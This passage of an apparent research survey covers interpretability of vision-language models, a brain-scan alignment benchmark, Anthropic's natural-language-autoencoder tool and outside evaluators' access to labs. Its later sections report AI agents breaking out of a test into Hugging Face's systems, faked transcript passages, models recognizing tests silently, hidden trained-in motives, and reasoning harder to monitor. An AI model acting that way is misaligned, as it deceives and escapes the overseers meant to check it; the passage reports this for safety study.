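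Training random heads, the more important comparison, gave about 88% of the improvement on SPair-71k in Qwen and 92% in InternVL. Most of the gain therefore came from training some attention heads on this task, not from choosing the right ones. Zhang had set the criterion in advance as a 3-point advantage over random heads, and InternVL's advantage was only 2.1 points. Someone who only wanted the best accuracy on photographs would train all the layers, which doesn't require the diagnosis.

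Zhang found stronger evidence for the diagnosis by recording how the comparison heads distributed their attention in the model trained in all its layers, then imposing that pattern on the original model. This alone recovered 35–51% of the training's benefit in Qwen and 21–30% in InternVL, while patterns from random heads recovered at most 7%. Training that could change any layer had therefore made a helpful change to what these heads attend to. But restoring the heads' original attention pattern in the trained model removed at most 17% of the benefit in Qwen and 5% in InternVL, so improving the comparison heads is one way to fix the failure, and training evidently also fixed it in other ways.

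Other repairs rely less on internal findings. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on edited pictures from 11.6% to 65.2%. The researchers then put groups of the fine-tuned layers into the original model. Replacing only the middle layers gave 24.3% accuracy, and accuracy rose most when the replacement was extended from the last 14 layers to the last 20. However, the fine-tuning changed every layer, so the diagnosis did not guide it. The training pictures also came from the same collection as the test pictures, with small changes in colour and quality, so the improvement may not extend to other counting tasks.

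For the card task, Dai and colleagues got the largest improvement without changing the model. They had it transcribe the cards as structured text, then passed the text to an ordinary program that tries every combination. With eight cards, valid choices rose from 11.75% to 96.75% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 14.00% to 89.50% for Gemma-3-12B. When the models transcribed the cards and then made the choice themselves, they scored only 10.50% and 10.25%. Transcribing the cards was therefore not enough by itself, unlike writing the facts down in the two-step prompting of *Compose and Fuse*.

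The program needs a complete transcription and formally stated rules, which few everyday questions provide. Gemma-3-4B left out cards in 1,151 of its 1,200 transcriptions, and its rate of valid choices with eight cards fell from 10.25% to 0.50%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 5.75% to 92.25% with eight cards but got worse with four, where it often stopped before listing all four.

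## Do results from small open models apply to the strongest models?

Most of the models that researchers have probed, patched and retrained have roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The leading models run only on their developers' systems, so most other researchers can test them only through their inputs and outputs. These tests can show whether a stronger model still makes a smaller one's errors, but not whether the errors have the same cause.

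### Larger models of the same family

Some open families come in several sizes with similar designs and training, so they offer the fairest test of what size changes. Greater size helps with some failures but not others. Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT were better at naming dog breeds, and larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 chose valid sets of cards more often, though still in a minority of grids. But there is no sign that size helped when Lan and colleagues replaced the object that a question asked about. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL still answered "yes" about as often as the 8-billion version, and more often than the 4-billion one. The 4-billion version also said "yes" slightly less often to the original photographs, so its lower rate may not reflect better perception.

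Internal findings can also change with model size. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the probe clearly outperformed the yes/no margin in the smallest model but barely did so in the largest. A researcher who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that its hidden states held much information that its outputs didn't. It would be risky to assume that the probe's advantage keeps shrinking up to frontier models, because the largest model's scores left little room for a difference.

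Results about particular layers are the least likely to apply to the strongest models, because even versions of one model, such as Gemma 4, can differ in whether they have an image encoder.

Small models can show that a kind of failure is possible. VELens gives fairly good evidence that a decoder can receive information about an object's colour and still name the wrong one. It also estimates how many of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors this explains, but that estimate is almost no help in predicting the percentage for GPT-6 Astra. Criticisms of methods are the findings most likely to apply to the strongest models too, because a flawed average or a badly chosen layer gives misleading results in a model of any size.

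Researchers may already have generalized too far from one network. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had a clear meaning. Partly because of such results, many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, instead attributes the unclear neurons to flaws in InceptionV1's design and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

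Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, which would remove size as the main obstacle. He calls this a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that benefits if people believe it. In a forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether such techniques work on the labs' unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of the techniques do.

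### A task that defeated the models of July

Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) found a large improvement on a visual task within a few months. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, they asked models whether two scans of the same brain were lined up. One was an MRI scan, which shows anatomy, and the other was a PET scan, which shows where a radioactive tracer has collected. Software usually aligns the scans, and people check the result by eye because automatic checks are unreliable.

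The researchers took 52 well-aligned pairs and made a misaligned copy of each by shifting the PET scan by 2.5–10 mm, rotating it by 3.5–10 degrees, or both. They showed each of the 104 cases in two ways, with the MRI as a half-transparent overlay and with only the outlines of brain structures drawn over the PET scan. The prompt wording was the same for aligned and misaligned cases, so a model that ignored the pictures would average only 50%. The table gives accuracy without examples and with two examples in the prompt, one aligned and one misaligned.

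| Model | Outlines, no examples | Outlines, two examples | Overlay, no examples | Overlay, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 57.7% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 50.0% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 74.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 58.7% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 75.0% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 89.0% |
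| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Anyone who had tested OpenAI's best models with outlines in July would have reported that they couldn't do the task, but GPT-6 Astra can, with limits. Given outlines and no examples, it accepted every aligned pair but missed 52% of the misaligned ones, and it was reliable only when the misalignment was large. Its accuracy was 74.0% on 104 cases, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

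Callaghan and colleagues then tested models on 30 pairs that alignment software had actually misaligned and 10 that it had aligned correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 80–90%. Calling every pair misaligned would score 75%, but GPT-6 Astra accepted all 10 correct pairs and caught 73–87% of the misaligned ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with outlines and no examples (93% against 80%).

Some of the earlier failures probably came from a model's threshold for calling an overlay misaligned. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, caught only 15.4% of the misaligned overlays and accepted every aligned one. With two examples, it caught 98.1% of the misaligned overlays but accepted only 65.4% of the aligned ones. Its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 81.7%, and its errors changed from missed misalignments to mostly false alarms. Even without examples, the model may have been able to tell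 many of the pairs apart but had too high a threshold for answering "misaligned".

The same could be true of the small open models. LLaVA-1.5-7B called every pair aligned, and Qwen3-VL-8B called every overlay misaligned. As with Qwen3-0.6B, which always answered "yes", a score of exactly 50% from a model that never changes its answer doesn't show that it detected nothing. The logits for the two labels would show whether the same thing happened here.

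Size is not the obvious explanation either. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, also scored 50.0% without examples. After Callaghan and colleagues trained it on up to 2,143 scan sessions shown as outlines, it exceeded 98%, better than any frontier model in the study, as did a plain image classifier with 11 million parameters. But when the researchers switched from outlines to overlays, the trained MedGemma called every pair aligned. GPT-6 Astra's advantage is that it does fairly well with both outlines and overlays without training on the task.

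For research on model internals, this result is a reason not to treat a small model's failure as a fixed limit. It leaves open whether the untrained MedGemma already encoded the misalignment but failed to report it, or learned to encode it only during training. Probing the untrained model's hidden states would be a first step toward finding out.

Other failures persist in stronger models. GPT-6 Astra did much worse than people on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than people on the conflicting and divided evidence in *C3PO* and missed many false claims about film sound. These errors look like those of the open models, but only examining a model's internal representations could show whether it lacked the evidence or failed to use it.

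### What developers read inside their own models

Anthropic has long had a team working on this kind of access, aiming to fully explain a network's mechanisms by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and other work is more urgent. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading what models write as they reason, and newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

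Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The developers are still interested in hidden states, but they have mostly stopped trying to explain everything in them before using any of it.

The approach that Lindsey finds more tractable is to translate hidden states into text. One version comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with three copies of a language model:

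1. The first copy stays unchanged and supplies a hidden state.
2. The second learns to turn that hidden state into a written description.
3. The third learns to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. If the description left out something important, the third copy would have trouble recovering it. The method requires no labels, so it can find properties that nobody thought to train a probe for.

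*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results from using this method on Claude. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the descriptions had signs that it recognized the situation as a test, though it never wrote so, compared with under 1% in ordinary conversations. The difference is encouraging, but test prompts also sound more artificial than ordinary conversations, and a translator that reacted only to that would produce the same result.

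In another experiment, an automated investigator had to find a motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It succeeded only 12–15% of the time with the translations, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong. One included a false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch that by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods. Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of compute, at hundreds of tokens per hidden state. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses similar tools to monitor models in use, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

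The translator also has the flexible probe's problem in an extreme form, because a complete language model can easily combine separate facts by itself. So a description that places Nora's coat on the left would not prove that the original model had combined those facts.

Anthropic's announcement gives only text examples, and the translator was trained on hidden states from text. In many models the hidden states of image tokens lie in a different region, so a translator trained on text might describe them badly. Researchers can test this on open models, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained translators. Anthropic has also shared a simpler tool related to the logit lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, and ask readers to treat it as preliminary. Descriptions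 of a photograph are easier to check than descriptions of a hidden motive, because anyone can see what the photograph shows.

### What outside assessors can see

Outsiders can now use some of the developers' tools, but rarely on the developers' best models. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't run the main model involved. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated had passages that the agents had successfully faked. By Henry's count, the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report.

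Both companies have since announced closer access. In October, Anthropic promised a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). This access might well include hidden states, since some Anthropic employees study them.

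OpenAI named four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of their assessments differ a lot. The table draws on descriptions Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training.

| Assessor | What the assessor gets or does |
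|---|---|
| Goodfire | Analyses model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training |
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems |
| METR | Samples from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their unedited written reasoning, transcripts, selected internal evaluations |

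Only Goodfire's description explicitly covers internals. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Apollo might be able to record hidden states, because a checkpoint contains all of a model's parameters, but only if its staff can run their own code on the checkpoints rather than just send prompts. METR's sampling and Transluce's transcripts are outputs, even if the public never sees them.

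OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce agrees that its terms aren't comparable. Transluce has six weeks, needs OpenAI's approval for any further access, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

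These programmes were set up to find deception, sabotage and gaps in monitoring, so questions about pictures and sound aren't their priority. Answering those questions would require less access in one respect, because hidden states from the released model would be enough to find out why it misreads a photograph. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise during its development.

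Even researchers with access to the strongest models may be unable to publish all their evidence. In November METR, which had unusually deep access, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Details of how a leading model processes images could easily be withheld for the same reason.
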